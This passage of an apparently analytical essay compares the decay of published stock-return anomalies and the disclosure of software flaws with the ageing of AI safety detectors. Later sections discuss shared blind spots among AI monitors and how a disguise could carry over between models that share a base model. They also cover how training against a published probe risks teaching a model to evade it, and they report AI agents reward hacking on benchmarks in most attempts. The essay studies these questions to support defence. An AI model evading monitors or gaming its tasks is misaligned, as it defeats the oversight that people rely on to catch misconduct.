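| Through 2005 | 48 (99%) | 26 (92%) |
| 2006 onward | 19 (80%) | 7 (67%) |

Even in the early period, leaving out the smallest companies removes almost half of the return. Much of what the original papers reported therefore came from stocks that a large fund could hardly have bought in quantity. From the early period to the later one, the return fell by 60% among all stocks and by 73% among the larger companies. We would expect a steeper fall among larger companies if trading caused it, because their shares are cheaper to trade. But the comparison is rough because Chen and Welch dropped anomalies that left too few large companies to form a portfolio.

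Chen and Welch then applied the same correction for luck that had made the older anomalies look solid. Among larger companies after 2005, the t-statistics had a variance of only 1.09, and noise alone would give 1, so the correction counts just 8% of each return as real. The best anomaly, a measure of profitability based on cash, earned 66 basis points a month before the correction and only about 6 after it. They acknowledge that the result depends on what one assumes about unproven anomalies. Assuming that these earn the group's average rather than nothing raises the best anomaly's corrected return to about 13 basis points a month.

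Chen and Welch conclude that traders have largely competed these anomalies away, but their grid cannot show that publication was responsible. Many anomalies were already public before 2006, and journals published others later. The grid separates an earlier market from a later one that had both more published anomalies and better trading technology.

### Luck, changing risk or cheaper trading

**Data mining.** The main evidence that luck plays a larger role comes from the economists Linnainmaa and Roberts, who tested 36 accounting anomalies on the years before and after the original samples. Average alpha was about 60% lower in both periods than in the original samples. Publication can't explain the shortfall in the earlier years, because nobody could have traded on the papers then. Jacobs and Müller dispute these results, and the test assumes that a genuine anomaly would have worked equally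 well decades earlier, when companies kept different accounts and different people owned the shares. The results are also hard to reconcile with the foreign returns, which luck in American data can't explain.

Newer anomalies decay more than older ones. In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) compared 72 anomalies by their Sharpe ratios, which divide the average return by its volatility. The year of publication alone explained 30% of the variation in decay, and each later year added about five percentage points to the loss. Researchers who have used up the obvious ideas may be testing more complicated ones until something works. The signals did become more complex, but Falck and colleagues call their evidence for this explanation only suggestive. The same trend would appear if investors had become faster and better equipped to trade on new papers.

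**Changing risk premia.** Returns would also fall if investors came to demand less compensation for bearing a risk. *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?* (Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, 2022) classifies 199 anomalies by how the original papers explained them. It labels 59% as mispricing, 18% as compensation for risk and the rest as uncertain. If the labels were right and the risks stable, returns in the risk group should have held up best. Instead, they fell 71% after the original samples, against 42% for the others, although the difference is only marginally significant.

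Chen and colleagues infer that researchers either mistook mispricing for risk or found risks that faded. Publicity itself can make a premium fade, as Cochrane thinks it did for small-company stocks. Jacobs and Müller tested directly for changes in risk by adjusting returns for market risk and for the size and value factors of Fama and French. The decline after publication in the United States remained. A shift in those risks is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the adjustment cannot rule out changes in other risks.

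Cheaper trading is the hardest rival explanation to separate from publication because the two came at about the same time. The median anomaly in McLean and Pontiff's collection was published in 2001, the year American markets began quoting prices in cents instead of fractions of a dollar. Electronic trading spread over the next few years. Most months after publication therefore also had low trading costs.

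McLean and Pontiff addressed this by comparing published and unpublished anomalies within the same month. They subtracted the average return of all anomalies in each month, which removes anything that affected them all equally. After publication, returns were still below their original level, by 31.0 basis points, or 53%. But the decline before publication rose to 17.9 basis points, so the part that appeared only after publication shrank from 18.7 basis points to 13.1, or from 32% of the original return to 23%.

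Chen and colleagues found much weaker evidence that publication lowers returns, using a larger collection of anomalies and more recent data. They scaled each anomaly's original return to 100 basis points and allowed for a common drop after 2004, which they estimated at 60 basis points. For anomalies that the original papers had not attributed to risk, they then estimated no further decline after the end of the original sample (the estimate was a rise of 0.7 basis points). This regression did not measure publication separately, and with a standard error of 14.5, the result is also consistent with a decline of more than 20 points. Still, the drop after 2004 accounted for nearly all of the decline that had seemed to follow the end of the sample.

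Chen and colleagues also built a comparison group that McLean and Pontiff lacked. They used a computer to form 29,315 ratios from company accounts without using any theory, such as the change in a company's inventories divided by its total assets. For each published anomaly, they selected the ratios, about 6,000 on average, that had also predicted returns in the years the original study covered. After those years, the published anomalies kept 53% of their returns and the computer's ratios kept 51%. If publication had caused most of the decline, the published anomalies should have done noticeably worse than the unpublished ratios.

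This doesn't prove that publication is harmless, for two reasons. First, many of the computer's best ratios concern investment, share issues and unsold inventory, which journals also cover often. Traders who read that fast-growing companies do badly and sell their shares will weaken dozens of similar ratios at once, including those that no paper mentions. Second, the computer's ratios may have owed more of their original returns to luck. In that case, their returns fell because the luck did not recur, while returns on the published anomalies fell because traders competed for them. A laboratory that kept one detector private as a comparison would face the first problem if the private detector relied on much the same signal as the published one. Whoever learned to evade the published detector would often evade the private one too, so publication would appear to have done no harm.

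The computer's ratios do, however, strengthen the case for a market-wide change. Chen and colleagues found that the kinds of ratio that had worked best from 1963 to 1980 had average returns that did not fall from 1981 to 2004, even though journals published papers on several of the same themes in the 1980s and 1990s. After 2004 they earned only 40% of their original return. Investors may have known about these patterns for years before computers and low trading costs made them worth trading on a large scale. In that case the decline required both publication and cheaper trading, and there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

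The estimated effect of publication therefore depends on the comparison. It is a drop of 32% of the original return when McLean and Pontiff compare anomalies with their own earlier record, 23% when they compare them with other anomalies in the same month, and about zero when Chen and colleagues compare them with the computer-generated ratios. None of these researchers could randomly assign which anomalies were published or when. The nearest substitute might be differences in how long papers wait for journals to publish them. If some papers waited longer only because a referee was slow, the returns on their anomalies over the extra months would show how equally good anomalies perform in the same market when fewer people know about them.

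## What happens when many investors follow the same signal

Investors who crowd into an anomaly reduce its average return, and they can also cause one another sudden losses. Either can happen without the other. Thousands of people investing their own savings could eliminate the return without ever selling all at once. A few heavily indebted funds could ruin one another in a week by selling at the same time, even if most of the return remained. The fall in the average return is a poor guide to the risk of joint losses, which depends on who holds the positions and what would force them to sell.

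### Published anomalies begin to move together

McLean and Pontiff tested whether publication changes which strategies gain and lose money together. They compared each anomaly's monthly return with the average return of other anomalies already published and the average return of others not yet published. The table shows how many percentage points an anomaly's return rose, on average, when each of these averages rose by one point.

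| | Unpublished anomalies | Published anomalies |
|---|---|---|
| Before its own publication | 0.75 | −0.01 |
| After its own publication | 0.07 | 0.64 |

After an anomaly is published, its returns almost stop moving with those of unpublished anomalies and start moving with those of published ones. McLean and Pontiff suggest that unpublished anomalies move together because swings in investors' mood misprice many stocks at once. After publication, they suggest, an anomaly moves with other published ones mainly because professional traders move money into and out of them together.

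They did not observe those flows of money, and part of the switch may come from the method. Journals had published few anomalies in the early decades, so the average across published anomalies was noisy. By the end few anomalies remained unpublished, which made the average across those noisy. A regression understates the response to a noisy average, so some of the switch would appear even if traders had never read the papers.

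If the switch is real, it weakens the protection that funds get from holding many strategies. Suppose a fund divides its money equally among n equally volatile strategies. Its volatility is that of a single strategy multiplied by

√(1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between pairs of strategies. Across McLean and Pontiff's anomalies ρ was only 0.033, so a fund with ten of them would have 36% of a single strategy's volatility. If ρ rose to 0.5 (an invented value) because many funds traded the same ten, the figure would be 74%, about twice the risk the fund had planned for.

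This danger may be hard to see in ordinary months. The variance of returns on the stocks in these portfolios was 6.5% lower after publication than in the original samples, so a manager watching everyday volatility could conclude that the strategies had become safer.

### The losses of August 2007

In August 2007, some of the most consistently profitable hedge funds lost between 5% and 30% of their value, mostly within a few days. Nearly all of them picked stocks with quantitative models and held equal amounts long and short, so a market-wide move should hardly have affected them. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described 25-standard-deviation moves several days in a row, which should practically never happen if risk estimates are right.

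Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed the "unwind hypothesis" that at least one large fund had to close its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses on credit investments. They suggested that its trades moved prices against every fund with similar positions, and that those funds then had to sell too.

Competition had already reduced the profit on each dollar of stock, and managers had borrowed more to keep up the returns their clients expected. This borrowing probably made the funds more fragile. Funds commonly held $4 to $10 of positions for every dollar of clients' money.

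At 8 to 1 leverage, a fund with $100 million of client capital holds $400 million of stock long and $400 million short. If the stocks it owns fall by 3% and those it has sold short rise by 3%, it loses $24 million. It still holds $800 million of positions but has only $76 million of capital, so its leverage has risen to about 10.5 to 1. To get back to 8 to 1, it must close $192 million of positions, which pushes prices further against every similar fund.

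In a second paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2008) reconstructed the sequence from about 805 million trades. They simulated five portfolios based on well-known anomalies: three measures of value and two kinds of momentum. They also simulated a simple market maker, a trader who buys what others are rushing to sell and expects the price to recover.

- In July, the value portfolios lost money steadily and trading volume climbed. By July 26, a $5,000 trade moved a stock's price as much as a $353,000 trade had on July 2.
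- On Wednesday, August 1, the portfolios moved abruptly between about 10:45 and 11:30 in the morning. Khandani and Lo take this for a first, brief liquidation.
- On Monday, August 6, a larger liquidation lasted from the opening of the market until about 1 p.m. The simulated market maker lost money over the whole day for the first time in their data.
- By the close on Tuesday, August 7, a value portfolio with leverage of 8 to 1 would have lost 24% since the morning of August 1.
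- On Wednesday, August 8, real market makers seem to have withdrawn after two days of losses. With less money available to absorb the sales, a price momentum portfolio with leverage of 8 to 1 would have lost about 31% in two days.
- On Friday, August 10, prices turned around. By the close on the following Monday, all five portfolios were within 2% of their values on the morning of August 8.

Prices recovered once the selling ended, so the anomalies still worked. Funds that had cut their positions during the decline missed part of the recovery and so lost money permanently. A market maker who bought on August 8 and held for five days would have made 8.2% without borrowing.

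The best evidence for the hypothesis comes from which stocks people traded. If funds were closing positions based on these anomalies, trading should have been unusually heavy in the stocks that the anomalies ranked highest or lowest. Before July, these rankings had never explained as much as 5% of the differences in trading between stocks. In early August they explained more than 10%. On August 8 they also explained 13.9% of the differences in returns, the highest figure of the year.

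Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions and call their account speculative. They also cannot tell how much of the overlap came from journals, since funds may have built similar portfolios by using similar data and risk models. Still, their comparison with August 1998 suggests that the number of similar funds mattered. A crisis among bond-trading funds that month had no visible effect on the simulated market maker's returns, but trouble in credit markets nine years later apparently spread to stocks through funds that had grown enormously in between.

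### Attempts to measure crowding

A reliable measure of crowding might warn investors before such losses. The economists Dong Lou and Christopher Polk proposed one for momentum in *Comomentum*. The stocks a momentum trader would buy often belong to unrelated companies. If those stocks begin to rise and fall together, even after adjusting for market movements and common traits such as company size, one likely reason is that the same people are trading them. Comomentum is the average of these remaining correlations among recent winners and among recent losers.

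Lou and Polk found that momentum profits tended to last when comomentum was low, as if traders were correcting prices that had reacted too slowly to news. When comomentum was high, the profits tended to reverse and the strategy was more likely to crash, as if traders had pushed prices too far. Comomentum is still an indirect measure of trading based on prices, so it could also reflect news that affects many of the stocks and that the adjustment misses.

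Data on what institutions own provide a more direct test, and Pedro Barroso, Roger Edelen and Paul Karehnke used them to study momentum. *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting* summarizes their evidence as inconsistent with the view that crowding alone makes momentum crash. They argue that the danger depends on what traders believe about one another. If traders mistake other momentum traders' purchases for good news, they will keep buying and prices will overshoot, but if they realize that others are buying for the same reason they are, they will hold back.

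This need not contradict the account of August 2007, because crowding may be dangerous mainly when investors underestimate it. Khandani and Lo suggest that one likely cause of that month's losses was that few people knew how crowded these strategies were.

The cheapest approach uses only past returns. The original version of *Return-Decay Residuals*, from December 2025, fitted a falling curve to each strategy's performance and treated a shortfall from the curve as a sign of crowding. The revised version withdraws this interpretation. In its model, N traders compete for an opportunity worth a, and the return left on each unit they trade is

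a / (N + 1)

This return halves if the number of traders rises from one to three, or if *a* halves while the number of traders stays the same. No history of returns can show which of these happened.

The revision also shows how such a measure can appear to predict crashes when it doesn't. A terrible month lowers a strategy's recent performance, which raises the supposed crowding signal, and the same month counts as a crash. In random returns, with performance measured over 36 months, crashes were 1.6 times as likely in months with a high signal, but no more likely than usual in the following month. The original paper did not make clear whether it was measuring crashes in the same month as the signal or in the next.

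With the timing corrected, the signal made crash forecasts slightly worse for eight American strategies from 2015 to 2024. Results for Europe, Japan and the rest of the Asia-Pacific region were too imprecise to rule out a benefit or a harm. These results count against one measure of crowding built from returns, but they do not show that crowding is harmless.

### Decay that researchers attribute to crowding

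Researchers can easily blame crowding for a signal's decline without testing for it, as Tang, Mai and colleagues (2025) do in *AlphaAgent*. They built a system of language-model agents that invents stock signals, then compared its signals with older ones on an index of 500 Chinese companies. The older signals' predictions had a correlation of 0.022 to 0.036 with actual returns in the first year and close to zero five years later. Tang and colleagues attribute much of this decline to investors adopting the same strategies, but they had no data on who held or traded the stocks. A change in the market, or good luck in the early years, could have produced the same decline.

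Their own system's signals kept a correlation of about 0.02 throughout. The system penalizes any signal that resembles a known one, so this result is consistent with crowding. But the system also penalizes complicated formulas and checks that each signal fits a stated economic idea. The researchers tested these rules by removing them all at once, so the test can't show whether originality helped.

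Liu tested for crowding using 1,726 investment strategies that ten financial institutions had marketed to large investors. Each strategy had a simulated record before its launch and a real one after. With all strategies scaled to the same volatility, the average return fell from 3.6% a year in the six months before launch to 1.5% in the six months after. Comparing the twelve months before and after launch, it fell from 4.1% to 1.0%. To measure crowding, Liu counted how many strategies of the same kind had launched in the same year. This number had no detectable effect on the average decline.

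The number of similar strategies launched in a year did affect how well a strategy's simulated record predicted its first six months of real returns. Liu's estimates imply that when ten launched, an extra percentage point of return before launch was associated with 0.05 points more afterwards. When 105 launched, the largest number in the data, it was associated with 0.30 points more. New money temporarily pushing up prices, as in Pénasse's model, would explain this better than Liu's interpretation, which is that profits erode briefly until investors leave. Erosion should weaken the link between returns before and after launch, but the link was stronger when more strategies launched.

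Market conditions at launch mattered more than the number of competitors. Liu sorted the strategies into five groups by how well similar strategies had done over the previous year relative to their long-run average. In the group with the worst conditions, returns improved by about 0.8 points after launch, while in the two groups with the best conditions they fell by 3.5 to 4.5 points. When institutions launch products after a good run, returns will fall even if no competitor follows them.

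Still, a count of launches does not measure how much money investors put into each strategy. One popular product could cause more crowding than fifty that attracted little money. Liu's results are therefore weaker evidence against crowding as a cause of decay than against a simple link between decay and the number of similar products.

### Shared blind spots among AI monitors

AI companies can also crowd onto the same method, for instance by adopting one published design for probes. Each company's detection rate could then stay the same, or even improve, while their failures increasingly coincide. If two monitors each miss a share p of bad cases, the share that both miss is

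p² + φp(1 − p)

where φ is the correlation between their misses. Suppose each misses 20%. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of cases get past both, but at a correlation of 0.5 the figure is 12%. With five such monitors, about 3 cases in 10,000 would get past all of them if their misses were unrelated, and 2,000 in 10,000 if all five were copies of one another.

Shared training data could easily cause such an overlap. For example, GPT-5.4 labeled most of the programming attempts that Jiang and colleagues released. If it failed to recognize some kind of cheating, probes trained on its labels would learn to classify that cheating as honest work. Companies could choose different layers and probe designs and still have the same gap. Shared base models pose a similar risk. Two products built on the same open-weight model may have similar activations, so a disguise that works on one is likely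 to work on the other.

Companies that use language models to design their monitors may also end up with similar monitors. Tang and colleagues argue that language models asked for new stock signals tend to return to well-known ideas such as momentum. In their comparison, a rival system that didn't penalize imitation produced signals that varied less in quality, which they take as a sign that the signals were more alike.

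Researchers have measured how often language models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion and found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves.

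These results are a reason for concern about using one model to monitor another's output, particularly if the two are closely related. Neither study tested internal detectors such as probes. Probes read activations rather than answers, so their misses could overlap more or less than these figures suggest.

Companies could find out by running their detectors on the same cases and counting how often they miss the same ones, but they would have to allow for difficulty. Suppose half the cases are easy and no detector misses them, while each detector misses 40% of the hard half. Each then misses 20% overall. If two detectors' misses on the hard cases were unrelated, both would still miss 8% of all cases, twice the 4% expected from their overall rates. A high joint miss rate therefore doesn't prove that shared methods are responsible, much as a falling return doesn't prove crowding. A better test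 would compare pairs of detectors trained on the same data with pairs trained on different data, using cases of similar difficulty.

The comparison with markets is limited because a fund that sells moves prices against other funds, while a monitor that misses a case doesn't affect other monitors. Failures spread between companies only through people, for example when someone who has evaded one monitor tries the same disguise elsewhere or tells others about it. Recovery also differs. Prices rebounded within days in August 2007 because the forced selling stopped, but a shared blind spot will remain until somebody discovers it and each company fixes its monitor.

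## How attackers respond to published software flaws

Someone who reads about a software flaw may want to use it to break into other people's computers, whereas an investor who reads about a return anomaly wants a share of the profit. The potential attacker therefore resembles the misusers whom AI companies build detectors to stop. A software company can usually remove a flaw, while investors can correct a price mistake only by trading on it. Publishing a flaw therefore helps attackers use it and helps defenders remove it, and the outcome depends on which happens faster.

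Many security researchers try to give defenders a head start through coordinated disclosure. The finder of a flaw reports it privately to the software's vendor and sets a deadline. The vendor prepares a patch, an update that removes the flaw, and the finder publishes the details when the patch is ready or the deadline has passed. An intermediary such as the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University may pass on the report and later warn the public. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes the details at once, whether or not a patch exists.

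### When a flaw is worth attacking

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, model an attacker who first pays a fixed cost F for a working attack and can then make up to K attempts on computers chosen at random. A share n of all computers have the flaw, and the owners of a share θ of those have installed the patch. If a success is worth v and each attempt costs c, attacking pays when

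F < K[vn(1 − θ) − c]

Publishing a software flaw reduces the work needed to exploit it, because attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves. A patch increases the share of protected systems, but only as fast as owners install it.

Suppose an attacker can make 10,000 attempts at 10 cents each, a success is worth $10, and 5% of computers have the flaw (all invented values). Before anyone has installed a patch, the attempts would earn $4,000 more than they cost. An attacker who would first have to spend $6,000 to find the flaw and prepare the attack would lose money, so they don't attack. If publication cuts that initial cost to $500, attacking is profitable until 70% of owners have installed the patch. Attackers who have already spent the $500 will continue until 80% have, because only the cost of further attempts still matters to them.

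A vendor that releases a patch also unintentionally shows attackers that a flaw exists and roughly where it was, which lowers F as well. The model therefore doesn't determine whether attacks rise or fall after a patch, so Arora and colleagues examined data.

### Attacks on decoy computers

The researchers used network records from 14 honeypots, which are decoy computers with no legitimate users, so suspicious traffic is much easier to recognize as an attack. They chose 328 flaws at random from a public database and counted attempts to exploit each one during nine periods of five to seven days, from November 2002 to December 2003. They classed a flaw as secret until someone published it, as published while it was public but had no patch, and as patched once the vendor had released one.

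Their simplest analysis compared how attacks on the three groups changed from one period to the next. If attacks on published flaws rose by more than attacks on secret ones, they attributed the difference to publication. But the calculation contains a sign error. Attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 a day between the third and fourth periods, but they counted this as a rise of 1.96. The table shows the original averages, the averages with the sign corrected, and the results of a regression that compares each flaw with itself at different stages. All figures are changes in daily attacks per computer.

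| Event | Original average | Sign corrected | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a secret flaw | +0.74 | +0.25 | +0.11 |
| Patching a published flaw | −0.48 | +0.02 | +0.17 |
| Publishing and patching together | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.28 |

The original average and the regression seem to disagree about whether patching a published flaw reduces attacks, mostly because of the sign error. Even the corrected estimate of publication's effect is fragile, because it depends on attacks on secret flaws falling from 2.38 to 0.11 a day between the first two periods. Without that drop, the average effect of publication would be slightly negative.

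Arora and colleagues also fitted a model that accounts for how long ago each flaw became public and received a patch. In this model, as in the regression, publication raised attacks. Patching a known flaw reduced them by about 31 a day in a simulated case, which is hard to believe because published flaws in the data drew an average of only 0.45 attacks a day. The two analyses gave different results for the effect of a later patch.

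The timing of first attacks also suggests that attackers learn from patches. The first attack came an average of 40 days after publication for flaws without a patch and 16 days for flaws with one. But vendors may release patches fastest for flaws in popular software, which attackers would target quickly anyway.

Attackers used only 44 of the 328 flaws during the observation periods, so all these estimates depend on a small number of cases. The honeypots also recorded all attempts, including any that would have failed on a well-maintained computer, and could not capture attacks aimed at a particular organization. The sample of secret flaws contains only those that somebody later published. If some were published because attacks revealed them, the sample overstates how often attackers use secret flaws and understates how much publication increases attacks.

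### Attacks before and after a flaw became public

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw that is not yet public. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) looked for past zero-day attacks in records from 11 million computers running Symantec security software. They began with publicly known flaws and identified the malicious files that Symantec's antivirus program had linked to each. They then searched a log of past downloads for the first appearance of those files. If a file had reached a computer before its flaw became public, they counted a zero-day attack.

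A study of 11 million computers found 18 flaws from 2008 to 2011 that attackers had exploited before the flaws were disclosed, in what are called zero-day attacks. Eleven of the flaws had no previous record of such attacks. The attacks lasted an average of 312 days before disclosure, and the longest lasted 30 months. Fifteen of the flaws had each affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers, and the other three had each affected between 20,000 and 1.5 million.

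After a flaw was disclosed, the number of attacks exploiting it grew by a factor of 2 to 100,000, depending on the flaw. The number of different malicious files also grew, by 183 to 85,000 a day. Some of these were probably altered copies of the same program, but Bilge and Dumitras doubt that copying explains the whole increase. They think it more likely that many other criminals adopted an attack already known to work.

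The largest figures need caution because the measurement changed at disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by the antivirus program after it. The download log also missed attacks that used documents instead of programs, and attacks that sent each victim a slightly different file. Early attacks were probably more common than the log shows, so the increase looks larger than it was. The method found only about two of the ten or so zero-day flaws that Symantec's analysts listed each year.

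Attackers were already exploiting all 18 flaws before anyone published them. Some flaws may have become public because the attacks were spreading. If so, part of the later growth would have happened anyway. The result suggests that publication may enlarge an existing attack, but it can't show how often publication starts one.

Bilge and Dumitras measured the delay between disclosure and first attack for flaws with no recorded attacks before disclosure. Of those that attackers eventually exploited, 42% were attacked within 30 days. This figure excludes flaws that nobody exploited, so it isn't the chance that a newly published flaw will be attacked within a month.

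Attackers also kept using old flaws for years. For the 18 zero-day flaws, 58% of the antivirus signatures (patterns that identify particular malicious files) still matched new attacks when the study ended. Bilge and Dumitras concluded that four years of data was too little to estimate a half-life. Unlike a price mistake, which disappears as traders exploit it, a published attack keeps working on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the patch.

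### How quickly attacks began in 2025

The interval between patch and attack has since shrunk, according to Google's threat researchers, who measure "time to exploit", the average number of days from a patch's release to the first known attack. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives their averages as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means attacks began, on average, before the patch was released. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, links the latest fall to attacks on devices at the edge of company networks, such as routers, which security software often can't monitor. Attackers got in through software flaws in 32% of the intrusions that Google's security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025.

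The average can be −7 days even if most attacks come after the patch. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws 10 days after the patch and a tenth 160 days before it, the average is −7. The figure is also weak evidence of publication's effect, since an attack that precedes the announcement can't be a response to it. If anything, the trend suggests that more of the first attackers find flaws on their own.

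Publishing a flaw can draw in new attackers even when others are already exploiting it. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a set of flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before the patches came out in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. This one case doesn't show whether the three later groups needed the announcement, but the sequence resembles what Bilge and Dumitras found on a much larger scale.

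Rapid7 (2026), another security company, counted newly disclosed flaws that had severity scores of at least 7 out of 10 and were confirmed to have been attacked. The count rose from 71 in 2024 to 146 in 2025. It may have risen because attackers moved faster, researchers disclosed more flaws, or investigators confirmed more attacks. The sample in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026) is also selective, because it comes from the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks, and organizations rarely hire investigators for attacks that fail.

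### More attacks, but faster repair

Disclosure also puts pressure on vendors. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) uses records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. An earlier version of the paper concluded that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner, and that vendors patched flaws faster when CERT had disclosed them. Part of the second result may arise because CERT handled more serious flaws, which vendors would probably have fixed quickly anyway.

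Whether faster repair outweighs the extra attacks depends on two numbers. Let m be the factor by which disclosure multiplies daily attacks on an unpatched computer, and s the time that computer stays unpatched, as a share of what it would have been under secrecy. Disclosure then multiplies the total number of attacks on it, while it is unpatched, by

m × s

Suppose disclosure quadruples daily attacks but cuts the time a system is exposed from 300 days to 60. Total attacks fall by 20%, because 4 × 60/300 is 0.8. But if the owner doesn't install the patch until day 150, total attacks are double what they would have been without disclosure. The same announcement can protect owners who patch quickly and harm those who delay, because the exposed period depends on when the owner installs the patch as well as how quickly the vendor writes it.

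*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (2015) compares software flaws made public through full disclosure with those that went through limited disclosure. Full disclosure made attacks start sooner, spread faster and reach more of the target systems. A summary from Temple University adds that it left the total volume of attacks unchanged. Attackers did more early on but lost interest sooner. Early attacks still hurt owners who patch slowly, because their computers are exposed when the attacks arrive. The comparison has a selection problem, since the people who find flaws choose how to disclose them. Someone who sees a flaw already under attack has good reason to warn everybody at once, and such flaws would have attracted early attacks under either policy.

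Coordinated disclosure is meant to keep both m and s low by having the repair ready before attackers learn the details. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008) models how much time a public body should give the vendor before publication. In an early version of the model, neither permanent secrecy nor immediate disclosure was the best policy, because secrecy gives the vendor little reason to hurry and immediate disclosure leaves it no time to protect its customers.

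### What carries over to findings about AI models

The change in who attacks is probably the finding that applies best to interpretability. A few capable groups used most of the zero-day flaws against a small number of targets before disclosure, and many other attackers joined in afterwards. A paper explaining how to get past a company's detector would probably have a similar effect, since it would mostly help people who lack the resources to find a way themselves. A paper that only presents a working probe is less like announcing a flaw, because readers still have to discover what the probe misses.

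AI companies that run their models as a service have an advantage over software vendors because they can replace a detector for all users at once, without waiting for anyone to install an update. If the new detector works, θ in the formula for attackers would rise from 0 to 1 in a day. By contrast, the developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but people can keep their copies of the old one indefinitely, and the developer can't fix those copies however long the disclosure deadline is.

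Repair is also less certain for a model than for software. A software patch changes particular lines of code, and the vendor can usually check that the flaw is gone. A model's internal mechanism may have no such clean repair. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe have stressed this difference between AI and software. The activations that accompany cheating may also serve harmless tasks, so suppressing them could make the model worse at those tasks. If publication brings no repair, s stays at 1 and any rise in misuse is a net loss. A company can sometimes avoid this by adding a second detector that reads a different signal, which makes the mechanism harder to exploit without changing it.

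Pressing a language model's developer to act quickly may even be harmful. Software users benefit when publicity hurries a vendor, because the quickest response is usually a patch. But a developer rushing to stop a model from cheating might train it against a published probe, which risks teaching the model to evade the probe. A disclosure deadline like those used in software security would therefore suit a weakness in a detector, which the developer can replace, better than a finding about the model's own behavior.

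## How internal detectors age when nobody reacts to them

Some of a detector's loss of accuracy after publication would have happened without publication, like the 26% out-of-sample decline that McLean and Pontiff found for return anomalies. The detector's builders may have fitted it to a narrow set of examples, or the developer may have updated the model whose activations it reads. This loss is the baseline for judging the effect of publication.

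### Inputs unlike the training data

Google DeepMind's work on Gemini shows how much a probe's performance depends on the kind of input. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on prompts that differed from the training data. Security experts supplied the short attacks. The multi-turn attacks began as harmless conversations and gradually became malicious. For the long attacks, the researchers put a harmful request before, after or among repositories of harmless code. The table shows how often five of their probes failed.

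| How the probe combines token scores | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 63.3% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighted average | 10.0% | 35.9% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest average over ten tokens | 8.6% | 26.3% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
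| Learned weighted average, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 29.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Dilution explains most of the failure on long prompts. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a harmful request of 100 tokens supplies only one nine-thousandth of the scores in a plain average. A probe that takes the highest token score avoids this, but then any of the 900,000 tokens in a harmless prompt of that length can trigger a false alarm. One such design flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. As a compromise, the probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments averages scores within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

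Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much, because the activations no longer fitted in the processors' memory. The researchers also used the probe to classify the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to a language model. This combination made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

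None of the new designs solved the multi-turn problem. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks, even though its training data included multi-turn conversations. The moving-average probe missed only 5%, but it also flagged three-quarters of the harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

Kramár and colleagues also had an automated system try about 2,500 probe designs. The winners improved less on the final test than their search scores had suggested, partly because the system had selected runs that scored well by chance. Researchers who search through many stock traits have the same problem. Some of a new detector's apparent early decay will come from inflated initial scores rather than a real decline in performance.

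These results are for different inputs at one point in time, so they give a rate of ageing only if the mix of inputs changes. Suppose one attack in ten is multi-turn at first and the rest are short. The selected probe would catch about 90% of all attacks. If half the attacks later became multi-turn, the same probe would catch about 83%.

The company would see the same fall whether misusers had learned to spread out their requests or had started having longer conversations like everyone else. Comparing them with ordinary users is a rough way to tell the difference. If ordinary users' conversations have lengthened just as much, the fall could have happened without anyone reacting to the detector.

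### From synthetic examples to real cheating

A detector trained on narrow data can still work on other kinds of data. Goodfire trained its reward-hacking probe on simple, synthetic code examples, then used such probes to look for cheating by AI agents on long tasks. It examined three of the most capable open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks, and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Goodfire reports that the probes generalized well beyond their training data and caught cheating that a language model missed when reading the agents' written reasoning.

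To check what the probe's direction represents, the researchers searched ordinary web text for the passages that activated it most. One passage describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use. Another describes an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Neither resembles a coding exercise, which suggests that the direction represents something broader than a quirk of the synthetic examples. But a few passages can't establish a detection rate. And because the model stayed the same while the tasks changed, the result is no evidence that the probe would still work after the model is updated.

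When cheating is this common, most alarms from a reasonably accurate probe will be correct. If a developer made its models as honest as the model in Jiang and colleagues' neutral setting, most alarms would be false, and the developer could easily mistake this for decay in the probe.

### Whether signals survive an update

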